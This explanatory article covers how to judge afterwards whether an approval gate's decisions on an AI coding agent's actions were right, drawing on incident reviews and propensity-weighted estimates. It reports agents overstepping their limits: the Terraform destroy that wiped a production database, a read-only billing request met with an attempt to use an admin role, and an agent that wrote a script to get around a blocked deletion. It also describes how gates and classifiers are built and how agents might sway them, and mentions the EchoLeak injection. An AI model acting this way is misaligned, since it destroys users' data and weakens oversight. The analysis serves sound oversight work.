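# How to tell afterwards whether approving or denying an AI agent's action was right

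## What an approval gate decides and which outcomes stay hidden

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools as well as write text. A coding agent, for example, can read and edit files, run shell commands and contact other machines over the network. Each of these steps is an action, and all the actions taken on one task make up a run. Some actions delete data or send it to the wrong place, so developers put an approval gate in front of them. The gate is a person, a fixed rule or a second model that approves or denies a proposed action before it runs. Each such decision is a call.

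People who operate these gates want to know which decisions were right, but their records cover only the decision that was made. A denied action never ran, so it has no outcome to inspect, and the record of an approved action doesn't show what would have happened if the gate had stopped it.

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asks the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, a branch is a named line of work. Local branches sit on the user's machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, builds a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them. Anthropic, which adapted the case from its internal incident log, wants its gate to block the command because the request was vague,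 the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the local branches. If the gate blocks it, the branches survive, but nobody learns whether deleting them would have lost work that someone needed.

### Two gates in use

Claude Code originally asked its user before running commands or changing files, and it still does in manual mode. Anthropic put the share of these prompts that users accepted at 93% in March and at 97% in August, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users click through by reflex. In auto mode, a model approves or denies actions in the user's place.

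Most actions never reach that model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation lists a fixed order of steps, and the first one that matches an action determines what happens to it. Rules written by the user or organisation come first, and they allow an action, deny it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command. Next, read-only actions and edits to files inside the project run automatically, with a few exceptions; the user can review those edits later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, the model that stands in for the human approver.

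The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An action runs if the filter allows it. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Judging the classifier's decisions later depends partly on knowing what information it had. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands themselves. Current versions leave out read-only lookups and add the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain hostile text from a web page or a file. As a result, the classifier sometimes cannot determine where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel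 a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job in a query or made it up. In the branch case, it has the words "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches that the agent retrieved.

It also has instructions on what counts as consent. Some blocks are unconditional, while others do not apply when the user has asked for exactly this action. Anthropic's configuration guide gives the example that a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push (a command that overwrites shared history), but a request to force-push this branch does.

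OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a different kind of gate, in which a second agent, instead of a person, reviews requests from the coding agent Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network, and it must request approval to go beyond those limits. The reviewer reads a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, Codex's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs. It does not see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. If it denies a request, it gives Codex its reasons, and Codex must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user.

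So Codex's reviewer could have read the list of branches and checked whether they held unmerged work. The two gates might reach opposite decisions on the same command, and each decision might be reasonable given the information that gate had.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven.

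Most actions are never reviewed, but an error count should include them too, because a fixed rule can wrongly allow an action. Anthropic warns that a narrow allow rule can let a destructive argument through without the classifier checking it. Some denials, however, reflect no judgement about the action and have to be left out of the count. When Anthropic's server reviews a session's actions but returns no verdict on one of them, Claude Code denies that action rather than run it unreviewed.

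### Four results, two outcomes

A call has one of four results, depending on what the gate did and what the action was.

| The action was... | Gate approves | Gate denies |
|---|---|---|
| harmless and within what the user authorised | Right approval. The action runs and its outcome is there to see. | Wrong denial (a false positive). The harmless outcome never occurs. |
| harmful, or beyond what the user authorised | Wrong approval (a false negative). The damage or overreach occurs, though perhaps nobody notices. | Right denial. The damage or overreach never occurs. |

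Harm and authorisation are separate tests, and an action has to pass both. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) isolates the authorisation test with a benchmark. Each of its language scenarios keeps the request, the policy and the operation's effect fixed across four contexts and changes only the evidence of permission, so the same operation is right to allow in one context and wrong in another. Gates can also recognise one route to permission, such as an active grant, but miss an equally valid one, such as an accepted handoff. In the branch case, approval would have been wrong if the user had authorised only local deletions, even if every remote branch turned out to be worthless.

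The harm test uses what statisticians call potential outcomes. Y(approve) is what follows if the gate lets a proposed action run, and Y(deny) is what follows if the gate stops it. Both are possible until the gate decides. The decision makes one of them real, and the other becomes the unobserved branch.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the same notation with loans. When a lender approves an application, repayment records eventually show whether the borrower defaults. When the lender refuses, there is no loan and so no repayment record. The lender can treat the outcome of refusal as known and ignore it, because a loan that was never made cannot default. The outcome of denying an agent's action, Y(deny), can't be ignored in this way, because the agent carries on after the denial. It may delete only the local branches, ask the user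 which ones to remove, or look for another way to carry out the denied action. Y(deny) is also the only outcome that a denial reveals. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Those seven histories don't show what the original requests would have done.

An evaluator needs that missing outcome. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial of a risk score for judges setting bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, they grade each decision against the baseline potential outcome, which is what would happen if the decision-maker did not intervene. For a gate, the baseline is Y(approve). As far as harm goes, then, whether a denial was right depends on an outcome that the denial itself prevents anyone from observing.

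An approval doesn't have this problem in principle, because the action runs and Y(approve) happens, but somebody still has to notice the outcome. If the gate had approved the branch deletion, a colleague might have noticed the work was gone that afternoon or a month later, or might have assumed that someone had deleted it on purpose. A leaked password can go unused for a long time. A lack of complaints is therefore weaker evidence that an approval was right than it looks, but there is at least an actual outcome to investigate.

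Data have selective labels when the outcome is recorded only for cases that received one of the two decisions. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The released defendants are not a random sample, so their record is a poor guide to how the detained ones would have behaved.

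Using only the accepted cases can be very misleading. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example of a model with a single parameter θ that accepts a case whenever θx is at least zero. Once θ is positive, every accepted case has x = 1 and the same label, y = 1. Fitting the model to those cases pushes θ to the largest value allowed, whatever labels the rejected cases would have had. Similarly, if a gate always denies remote deletions, its approvals include no remote deletions that could show the policy is too strict.

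A footnote in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist for every case but are hidden from those that come into being only on acceptance. Denied actions have both kinds. Anyone with access to the server could have checked after the denial whether the old branches held unmerged work. Whether a colleague would have needed that work, had a second copy, or noticed the loss in time to restore it depends on events that never took place.

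### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether the gate was right to stop the branch deletion may have different things in mind.

A reviewer may want to know whether the decision was sound given the information the gate had. The classifier had a vague instruction and an irreversible command, so a denial looks sensible, and facts discovered later do not change that. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decision-making, makes the general point that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes also depend on uncertainties the decider does not control. Grading against an answer key compiled with different information can therefore penalize a sound decision or reward a poor one.

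Or they may want to know whether this particular command would have done harm. The answer depends on Y(approve) in this one case, regardless of how good the gate's judgement was. The denial may have been sensible even if the branches were dead and the command would have done no harm.

An operator deciding whether to keep, loosen or replace the gate usually wants to know how often it errs over thousands of calls. A gate with a low error rate can still have got the branch case wrong.

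There are four ways to check afterwards whether approving or denying an action was right: reviewing the case, estimating from logs, replaying the action in an isolated copy, and testing with planted cases (actions whose right answer was fixed beforehand). They are not all suited to the same question, and this causes some of the disagreement about which is best.

No amount of data on averages would settle a single case. The effect of a decision on one case is the difference between the outcome that occurred and the outcome that would have followed the other decision. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) explains that nobody can estimate this difference for an individual, so researchers use averages over groups instead. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache. A large randomised trial of aspirin can show how likely the pill is to help her. Once she has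 taken it and the headache has gone, the same trial gives only indirect evidence about whether the aspirin was the reason.

Numbers make the limit visible. Imagine a very large trial that approved or denied deletions just like this one at random. Say that people lost work in 10% of the approved cases and in 4% of the denied ones, where the agent went on to delete something by another route. Now take one denial after which nobody lost anything. Did it save any work? The answer depends on how the two groups of losses overlap:

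- If every case that went wrong after a denial would also have gone wrong after an approval, denial rescued 10 − 4 = 6% of all cases.
- If none of them would have, denial rescued the full 10%.

Denials ended without loss in 96% of cases, so the chance that this one saved something lies between 6/96 and 10/96, or roughly 6% to 10%. A bigger trial of the same kind cannot reduce that range to a single figure, because each case shows the outcome of only one decision, approval or denial. *Causes of Effects* (2021) derives such ranges from population data and the structure of the causes involved, and finds that they can still be very informative. Here the range means that the denial probably saved nothing. But it applies to a class of deletions, and finding out whether the branches on this particular server held somebody's unmerged work requires looking at them.

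### Why a good gate can be wrong in most of its denials

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its complete two-stage classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and let through 17% of dangerous ones. The first rate was measured on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and the second on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones, so adding the second stage prevents most of the wrong denials but increases wrong approvals. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised, for example by taking "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes) as consent to a force-push.

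The default classifier model has changed since then, so the figures describe an older gate, but they still illustrate the arithmetic. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions reaching the gate is dangerous, then 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones, and the gate denies 83 of those. It also denies 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Only about one in six of its roughly 483 denials is therefore right.

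Nothing is wrong with the gate in this example. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that a tiny error rate on the former produces more denials than a high detection rate on the latter. In symbols, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the rate of wrong approvals among dangerous actions and f the rate of wrong denials among harmless ones, then the share of denials that are right is

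p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

The result swings widely with p, which in this example is an assumption:

| Dangerous actions | Right denials per 100,000 | Wrong denials per 100,000 | Share of denials that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

With these error rates, right denials outnumber wrong ones only if more than about 1 in 210 actions is dangerous. An operator cannot calculate p, the proportion of actions that are dangerous, from the log without knowing which of the denied actions were dangerous.

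A count of denials is therefore weak evidence of a gate's quality. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, had included a denial since mid-May, and took this as evidence that auto mode was "doing real work". That may be true, but the figure would be the same if nearly all of those denials had blocked harmless actions.

Wrong approvals are hard to find for a different reason, which is that they are rare. In the 1-in-1,000 case, there are 17 among 99,517 approvals, or about one in 5,900. A reviewer could read randomly chosen approvals for weeks without finding a mistake, though mistakes turn up often among randomly chosen denials.

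## Judging a call by what was known at the time: incident reviews

Hospitals, airlines and software companies have long investigated human decisions. Many of their investigators try to set aside how a decision turned out and ask what the person could see at the time and why the decision looked sensible. Reviewers who apply this approach to an AI agent's actions judge each approval or denial by the information available to the approver, so their main job is to reconstruct that information.

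Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, builds on local rationality, the principle that people do what is reasonable given their limited knowledge, goals and resources at the time. He argues that most accidents grow out of ordinary work, in which people do what usually succeeds. If a company dismisses whoever made the fatal decision and changes nothing else, the next person will face the same circumstances and may well decide the same way.

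Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were, an effect that psychologists have studied in experiments. The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that every action is a gamble, including those that succeed. An approval can therefore turn out well or badly by luck, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether it was right. An approver who lets a force-push through without reading it has made a bad call even if nobody loses any work.

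This approach is also useful for gates because it works on denials. Reviewers can examine the information behind a denial even though the denied action never had an outcome. The approach also yields advice that an approver can follow, such as denying irreversible deletions when the request is vague. A rule to deny deletions that will turn out badly would be impossible to follow, because the approver can't know the outcome in advance.

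Understanding a decision is different from grading it, however, because a decision can make sense to the person who made it and still be wrong. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on keeping large services running, tells reviewers to assume that everyone did the right thing with the information they had. Reviewers adopt that assumption to avoid blame, so it is not evidence that the decision was right. To grade a call, a reviewer also has to compare it with what a competent approver would have done with the same information.

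The assumption is meant to get people to talk. John Allspaw described these "blameless" postmortems at the online marketplace Etsy in an essay reposted on Kitchen Soap (2013). Engineers must be able to say what they did, saw and assumed without fear of punishment. If the company punishes them, they stop volunteering details, managers learn less about how the work gets done, and the next failure becomes more likely. A human approver may have to admit, "I clicked yes without reading". If the approver was a model, the people who wrote its rules may still fear for their jobs.

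### An approval that deleted a production database

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code on the evening of 26 February 2026 to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a state file. The command "terraform destroy" removes everything listed in that file.

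He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as missing and began to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he fetched an archive containing the original state file from the old computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and, without his noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live system behind his course platform.

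The agent then said it would run terraform destroy because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool. This seemed logical to him, so he let it continue. The command deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with the network, the servers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

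A later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, adds that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts. The safeguard was therefore Grigorev himself, who was watching and could interrupt. He approved the command by seeing it and not stopping it.

### Reviewing the call step by step

A reviewer first preserves the record, before logs expire and memories shift. Grigorev's two accounts, for example, differ on what the agent said. In his post, the agent says that it cannot finish the deletion the other way and will run the command. In the interview, it calls the one-by-one deletions boring and asks whether it should just run the command. Only the session log could settle whether the agent was waiting for an answer or would go ahead unless someone interrupted.

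*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the agent and of the components around it, the exact versions in use, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. The paper notes that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under that default, someone who discovers a loss after two months may have no log to review. For a single gate decision, the record must contain at least seven items.

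| Item | What to keep | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request and any limits added later | The instruction to delete only the duplicates |
| Command | The exact command and the files it relied on | terraform destroy, and the state file then in place |
| Context shown | What the approver had in view | The agent's explanation, and perhaps the unpacking step |
| Policy version | The rules, settings and model version in force | Permission prompts switched off |
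| Verdict | Approve or deny, and who or what decided | Grigorev did not interrupt |
| Reason | The approver's reason, written down at the time | None; he explained it afterwards |
| Time | When the request, verdict and execution occurred | Whether the archive arrived before the cleanup had finished |

Operators can change a gate's rules, so a reviewer needs the policy text that was in force that day to tell whether a rule was bad or was misapplied. Anthropic explains that its classifier's prompt combines a fixed template with three parts that users can edit: which infrastructure to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow. The reasons for a decision are harder to collect. An action that clears the classifier's fast filter leaves no reasoning to save, and Ezell and colleagues caution that even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may not match the process that produced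 its answer.

Next, the reviewer reconstructs the situation as the approver saw it. Dekker advises describing the events in order, in the everyday language of the work, and avoiding labels such as "loss of situation awareness" until specific evidence supports them. The reviewer then works out what the person was trying to do, what they knew and where they were looking. A person may not notice a clue even when it is available. After an airliner flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that the plane was turning, but a busy crew might not have noticed what they showed.

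Similarly, the unpacking step may well have appeared in Grigorev's session. But he thought the cleanup was already done and the state file covered only the duplicates. Given that belief, terraform destroy was the right tool. If a classifier like Anthropic's had made the decision instead, a reviewer would have to reconstruct different information. The classifier would have received his instruction to spare the live system, the command that unpacked the archive and the command to destroy, but not the agent's reassuring explanation or the contents of the state file.

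The reviewer then states the options Grigorev had at that moment. He could let the command run, have the agent keep deleting resources individually, or ask for a list of what the command would remove, which Terraform can print without deleting anything. Getting the list would have taken a minute or two. The command was irreversible, and Terraform had already been wrong once that evening about which resources existed. By the standard of a competent approver with the same information, this was a weak approval, though an understandable one. Another reviewer could reply that Terraform's earlier error only seems like a clear warning to people who know the outcome. Reconstructing what Grigorev knew narrows that disagreement but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how much checking to expect.

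### Contributing conditions, and who changes what

The fourth step is to list the conditions that contributed. Cook rejects the idea of a root cause, because a serious accident needs several small failures that do no great harm on their own. Fortune (2026) nevertheless named one for the database deletion, a setup mistake on a new laptop. An AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), put it down to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Grigorev's own accounts support a longer list:

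- He put the new site into the existing Terraform setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although the agent advised against it.
- The only state file was on his old computer.
- He had turned off permission prompts.
- He handed over the archive before checking that the cleanup had finished.
- The database had no deletion protection, and its automatic backups disappeared with it.

Companies also name single causes. According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, engineers at AWS let its coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025, and the agent chose to delete and recreate an environment, interrupting a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Yet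 Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the lack of a second reviewer contributed too.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, describes incident analysis in AI safety as at an early stage and warns that collecting reports is not enough to learn from incidents. Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for sorting the causes of incidents involving an agent. System factors are present in every use of the agent and include its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, excessive access or a web page with hostile instructions. These factors lead to cognitive errors, the flaws closest to the harm, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out the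 action incorrectly. The term refers to observable behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind.

The framework produces hypotheses, but testing them often requires private data. Ezell and colleagues apply it to EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by hiding instructions in an email. They could not determine from public information whether Copilot had wrongly treated the instructions as the user's or had detected that they were malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

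The same distinction applies to the gate's errors. When Anthropic's classifier took "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, it made an error of understanding, and showing it more of the session would not obviously have helped. In the database case, a gate without the contents of the state file would have had an observation problem, which more information might have fixed.

Finally, the reviewer assigns each change to someone who will carry it out. Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and made backups outside Terraform's control, with a nightly test that restores one. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Cook is sceptical of remedies that block only the last step before an accident, because the same combination of failures is unlikely to recur and the remedy adds complexity. Grigorev is also wary of blocking individual commands.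 In the Rootly interview, he describes an agent that was blocked from using a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, but he still keeps both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts would be too much work for one person.

### The dispute over "should have"

Many reviews would reduce all this to the finding that he should have checked the state file. Dekker objects that such a statement describes something that did not happen, without explaining what did. US investigators once wrote that an airliner could have survived a violent shift in the wind if the crew had held the nose at 15 degrees, set a specific thrust and raised the landing gear on schedule. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the crew flew as they did. A series of these statements also makes a confusing evening look like a series of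 choices that somebody got wrong every time, when the people involved may not have noticed they had choices to make. Citing a broken rule also explains little, because people depart from written procedure on uneventful days too.

The point about forks applies less to permission gates than to cockpits, because a permission prompt offers a choice between two options at a recorded moment. But Grigorev got no prompt, and a user who accepts nearly every prompt by reflex may hardly be choosing, even though the log records a choice.

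A good reply to the rest of the objection is that nobody can prevent the next accident without some claim about what would have helped. Google expects postmortems to produce effective preventive actions, and anyone who proposes one assumes that it would have made the accident less likely or less bad. Cook's own account depends on such claims, because when he calls each small failure necessary for a catastrophe, he means that the catastrophe would not have happened without it. Dekker himself grants that counterfactual reasoning can help in the search for countermeasures.

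Part of the objection still holds, and it limits how reviewers can use these statements. "He should have checked" is a poor explanation of why he didn't. Engineers can test a claim about a safeguard, such as "Deletion protection would have stopped the command", on a copy of the system. Claims about what people would have done are less certain. A mandatory list of deletions might have saved the database, but only if Grigorev had read it carefully at eleven at night.

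### Why denials seldom get a review

These steps would work just as well on a denial, but in practice reviews usually follow harm. Google's common triggers are visible downtime, data loss, intervention by an engineer, slow recovery and a failure of monitoring, although anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a review. *Hindsight Bias*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, lists system failures, near failures and critical incidents as the usual triggers. A wrong denial is none of these. The agent loses a little time and finds another route, and nobody investigates. A denial may attract attention as a near miss, but only if someone already believes it stopped something bad.

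Public collections have the same bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent-related events, including accidents and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. Its main analysis covers the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. For systems that required approval, these include just one attack or attempted attack in the wild and one safety failure without an attacker. This might mean that approval gates work, that few such systems were in use, or that their failures rarely become public. The registry has no count of the agents in operation, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The registry also omits statistics on how well safeguards performed, because too few sources report it.

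An operator can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of denials. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 example, a sample of 50 would contain about 41 wrong denials. Reviewers might still find many of those 41 reasonable given the information the gate had. In that case, the fix is to change the gate's information or its rules.

Companies publicise some denials, usually as successes. In August 2026, Anthropic described three incidents that auto mode had "prevented" inside the company. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs using hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with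 full administrative control. After each denial, the agent found a safer way or checked with the user.

The billing story gives enough detail to show that the denial was right. Full control goes far beyond read-only access, so the action failed the authorisation test whatever would have followed. It might not have done any harm, since an over-powerful role does damage only if someone misuses it or makes a mistake with it. The story about the training jobs has the most alarming potential outcome but is the hardest to judge, because Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for, whether the jobs had saved their progress, or whether another safeguard would have stopped the deletions. In all three cases, "prevented" is a claim about what would have happened if the action had gone ahead, and it is better supported in some cases than in others.

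The stories show that the classifier can stop serious overreach in real work. Readers can't tell from them how often it does so, because Anthropic picked three successes and did not compare them with the harmless actions the classifier denied or the dangerous ones it approved.

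## Judging the gate on average: estimates from logged decisions

Statisticians estimate how often the gate is wrong over thousands of decisions, rather than grading each one as an incident review does.

The case for judging the gate on its average results is strong. Luck heavily affects how a single decision turns out, but it averages out over many decisions, and a statistician can estimate how much remains. This method also doesn't require reconstructing what the approver could see or deciding what a competent approver would have done. A log good enough to evaluate the current gate can also be used to evaluate gates not yet in use.

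There is a condition, however. Chance must have decided some of the calls, and somebody must have written down the odds.

### Counting denied actions by the few that ran

The basic method comes from survey sampling. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed how to estimate a population total when some members are more likely to be sampled than others. As the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains, their method weights each sampled member by one divided by its probability of selection. If a survey samples one farm in 20 and one factory in 100, each sampled farm counts as 20 farms and each sampled factory as 100 factories.

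A gate can produce such a sample through random release, which allows a small, random share of the actions it would otherwise deny to run so that their outcomes can be seen. An action's propensity is the probability that the gate approves it. For an action the gate would otherwise deny, the propensity is its chance of release.

Number the would-be denials and call the propensity of action i eᵢ. Let yᵢ be 1 if the action does harm when it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Let rᵢ be 1 if the gate releases the action and 0 if it doesn't. The operator wants the sum of all the yᵢ but sees yᵢ only where rᵢ is 1. The estimate is

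H = Σ rᵢ yᵢ / eᵢ.

This works because, for any single action, the factor rᵢ/eᵢ equals 1/eᵢ with probability eᵢ and zero otherwise, so its average is eᵢ × 1/eᵢ = 1. Each term therefore averages yᵢ, and the whole sum averages the true number of harmful actions. An estimate with this property is called unbiased, and the method is called inverse propensity weighting. It requires no assumptions about which actions are dangerous, but every eᵢ must be above zero and correctly recorded, and the random draw must be independent of the outcome.

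Now suppose a gate wants to deny 1,000 actions, 800 with a medium risk score and 200 with a high one.

| | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be denials | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of release | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Released | 40 | 2 |
| Harmful among the released | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of each released action | 20 | 100 |
| Estimated harmful actions | 2/0.05 = 40 | 1/0.01 = 100 |

The weighted estimate is 140 harmful actions in 1,000, or 14%. Dividing the three harmful releases by the 42 releases would give 7%, which is too low because the high-score actions had a smaller chance of being sampled. The remaining 860 or so denials stopped harmless actions, but they were wrong only where the user had also authorised the action. A reviewer can check that from the request without releasing anything.

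The same arithmetic can score a different gate. The weight becomes the candidate gate's probability of making the logged decision divided by the actual gate's probability of making it, so a decision that the candidate is twice as likely to make counts double.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, tested this on Microsoft's search engine Bing. An ad must reach a minimum score, the reserve, to appear above the search results. The researchers multiplied the reserves on each page by a random number, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7, and collected 22 million pages over five weeks. By reweighting those pages, they estimated how many ads, clicks and dollars other reserves would have produced. They also lowered the reserves by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. Randomising the reserves slightly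 raised the number of ads above the results and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

This is good evidence that the method works when the data suit it. Bing's data suited it very well because there were millions of cases, the changes to the rule were modest, and mistakes did almost no harm.

### Stripe's released payments

Card fraud is the closest industrial precedent for releasing denied actions. Stripe processes payments for online businesses and blocks those that its model scores as likely fraud. Nobody disputes a payment that never went through, so the company can't see whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes a new model trained on data from a year in which the old model had been blocking fraud. The new model looked much worse than the old one because the blocking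 had changed the data.

Stripe's simplest remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that scored above the blocking threshold of 50. Manapat works through invented figures. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50. Stripe releases 5,000 of those and finds 4,000 frauds, which stand for 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50 and go through anyway. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about 80% of its blocks are right. (Real fraud is far rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at around one payment in 1,000.)

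A flat 5% release rate wastes money. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs a lot and Stripe learns little from it, while the model's predictions are least certain for payments just above the threshold. Manapat's better scheme releases many payments that score 51, fewer at 60, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100. Stripe logs each payment's score, its chance of release, the action its score alone would have led to, and the action actually taken.

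An analyst can use those four items to test any threshold. Manapat's toy table has four payments with known outcomes. Two of them, with weights of 4 and 5, scored above 50, and only the second was fraudulent, so by weight five-ninths of the blocks at that threshold are right. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the legitimate payment through and catch just as much fraud. The analyst can use this log to compare any number of models, whereas a conventional trial would compare two on live traffic.

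Payments are easier to study than agents' actions for two reasons. First, cardholders check their statements and complain, usually within weeks, and Stripe allows about 60 days for complaints to arrive. A released agent action has no cardholder, so somebody has to look for the damage. Second, Stripe knows the price of a fraudulent payment in advance, so a company can set a monthly budget for letting fraud through. A destructive command has no such price, and whether anyone should release one in order to learn is a separate question.

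### One case worth a hundred

In the worked example, a single high-score action contributes 100 of the 140 estimated harms. The estimate would have been 40 if that action had been harmless, and 240 if the other released high-score action had also done harm. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically is from the truth, is about 103, and the first action accounts for 93% of the estimate's variance.

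An unbiased estimate can therefore be far from the truth in any one log. Suppose that exactly 100 of the 200 high-score actions are harmful. If each has a 1% chance of release, the gate releases none of the 100 in 37% of logs, one in another 37%, and two or more in the remaining 26%. The high-score estimate is then 0, 100, or at least 200. It averages to the correct 100 across logs, but more than a third of operators would get 0 and conclude that their gate's high-score denials had stopped nothing harmful.

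When Stripe tracked its model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped around. Manapat explains that one released payment with a score of 100 could carry a weight of 10,000, so the metrics changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) states more generally that the variance of the estimate has no upper limit as propensities approach zero.

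Manapat recommends computing error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing rows from the log at random, with repeats, and recalculating the estimate, perhaps a thousand times, to see how much it varies. This works well with tens of millions of rows. But if the log happens to contain no harmful high-score release, the redrawn samples won't either, and the bootstrap will return a narrow range around the wrong answer.

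A common remedy is to clip the weights. Capping them at 20 gives 3 × 20 = 60 harmful actions in the example. This estimate varies far less between samples than the unclipped 140, but it is biased downwards because the high-score actions now count for a fifth of what they should. Bottou and colleagues prefer to discard the cases with excessive weights and acknowledge the uncertainty this leaves. Without the high-score releases the estimate is 40, but the 200 actions they represented could include anywhere from 0 to 200 harmful ones, so the answer becomes a range from 40 to 240, plus sampling error on the 40. Collecting more of the same data will reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty from the discarded cases. If most of the uncertainty comes from those cases, the operator has to change the odds of release.

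How much the choice of cap matters depends on the data. In a simulation of an advertising system, *Beyond IPS* (2026) found that caps of 10, 20 and 100 gave errors within about half a percentage point of one another. The example above is much more sensitive to the cap, because much of the harm comes from the actions with the heaviest weights. Gates that work at all will tend to resemble the example, since the actions with the highest scores are the most likely to do harm and the least likely to be approved.

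Another remedy, self-normalising, divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the true number of cases. In the example the weights add up to exactly 1,000 (40 × 20 + 2 × 100), so the estimate stays the same. If the gate had happened to release three high-score actions, one of them harmful, the weights would add up to 1,100 and self-normalising would lower the estimate from 140 to about 127, correcting for an unluckily large sample of high scores. Self-normalising introduces a small bias that normally fades as the log grows, but *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the bias does not fade if the candidate gate makes decisions that the logged gate never made. When one weight is far larger than the others, the self-normalised estimate depends almost entirely on that one case's outcome.

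Releasing more high-score actions would reduce the variance without adding any bias. Those are also the actions that an operator least wants to run.

### Predicting the outcomes instead

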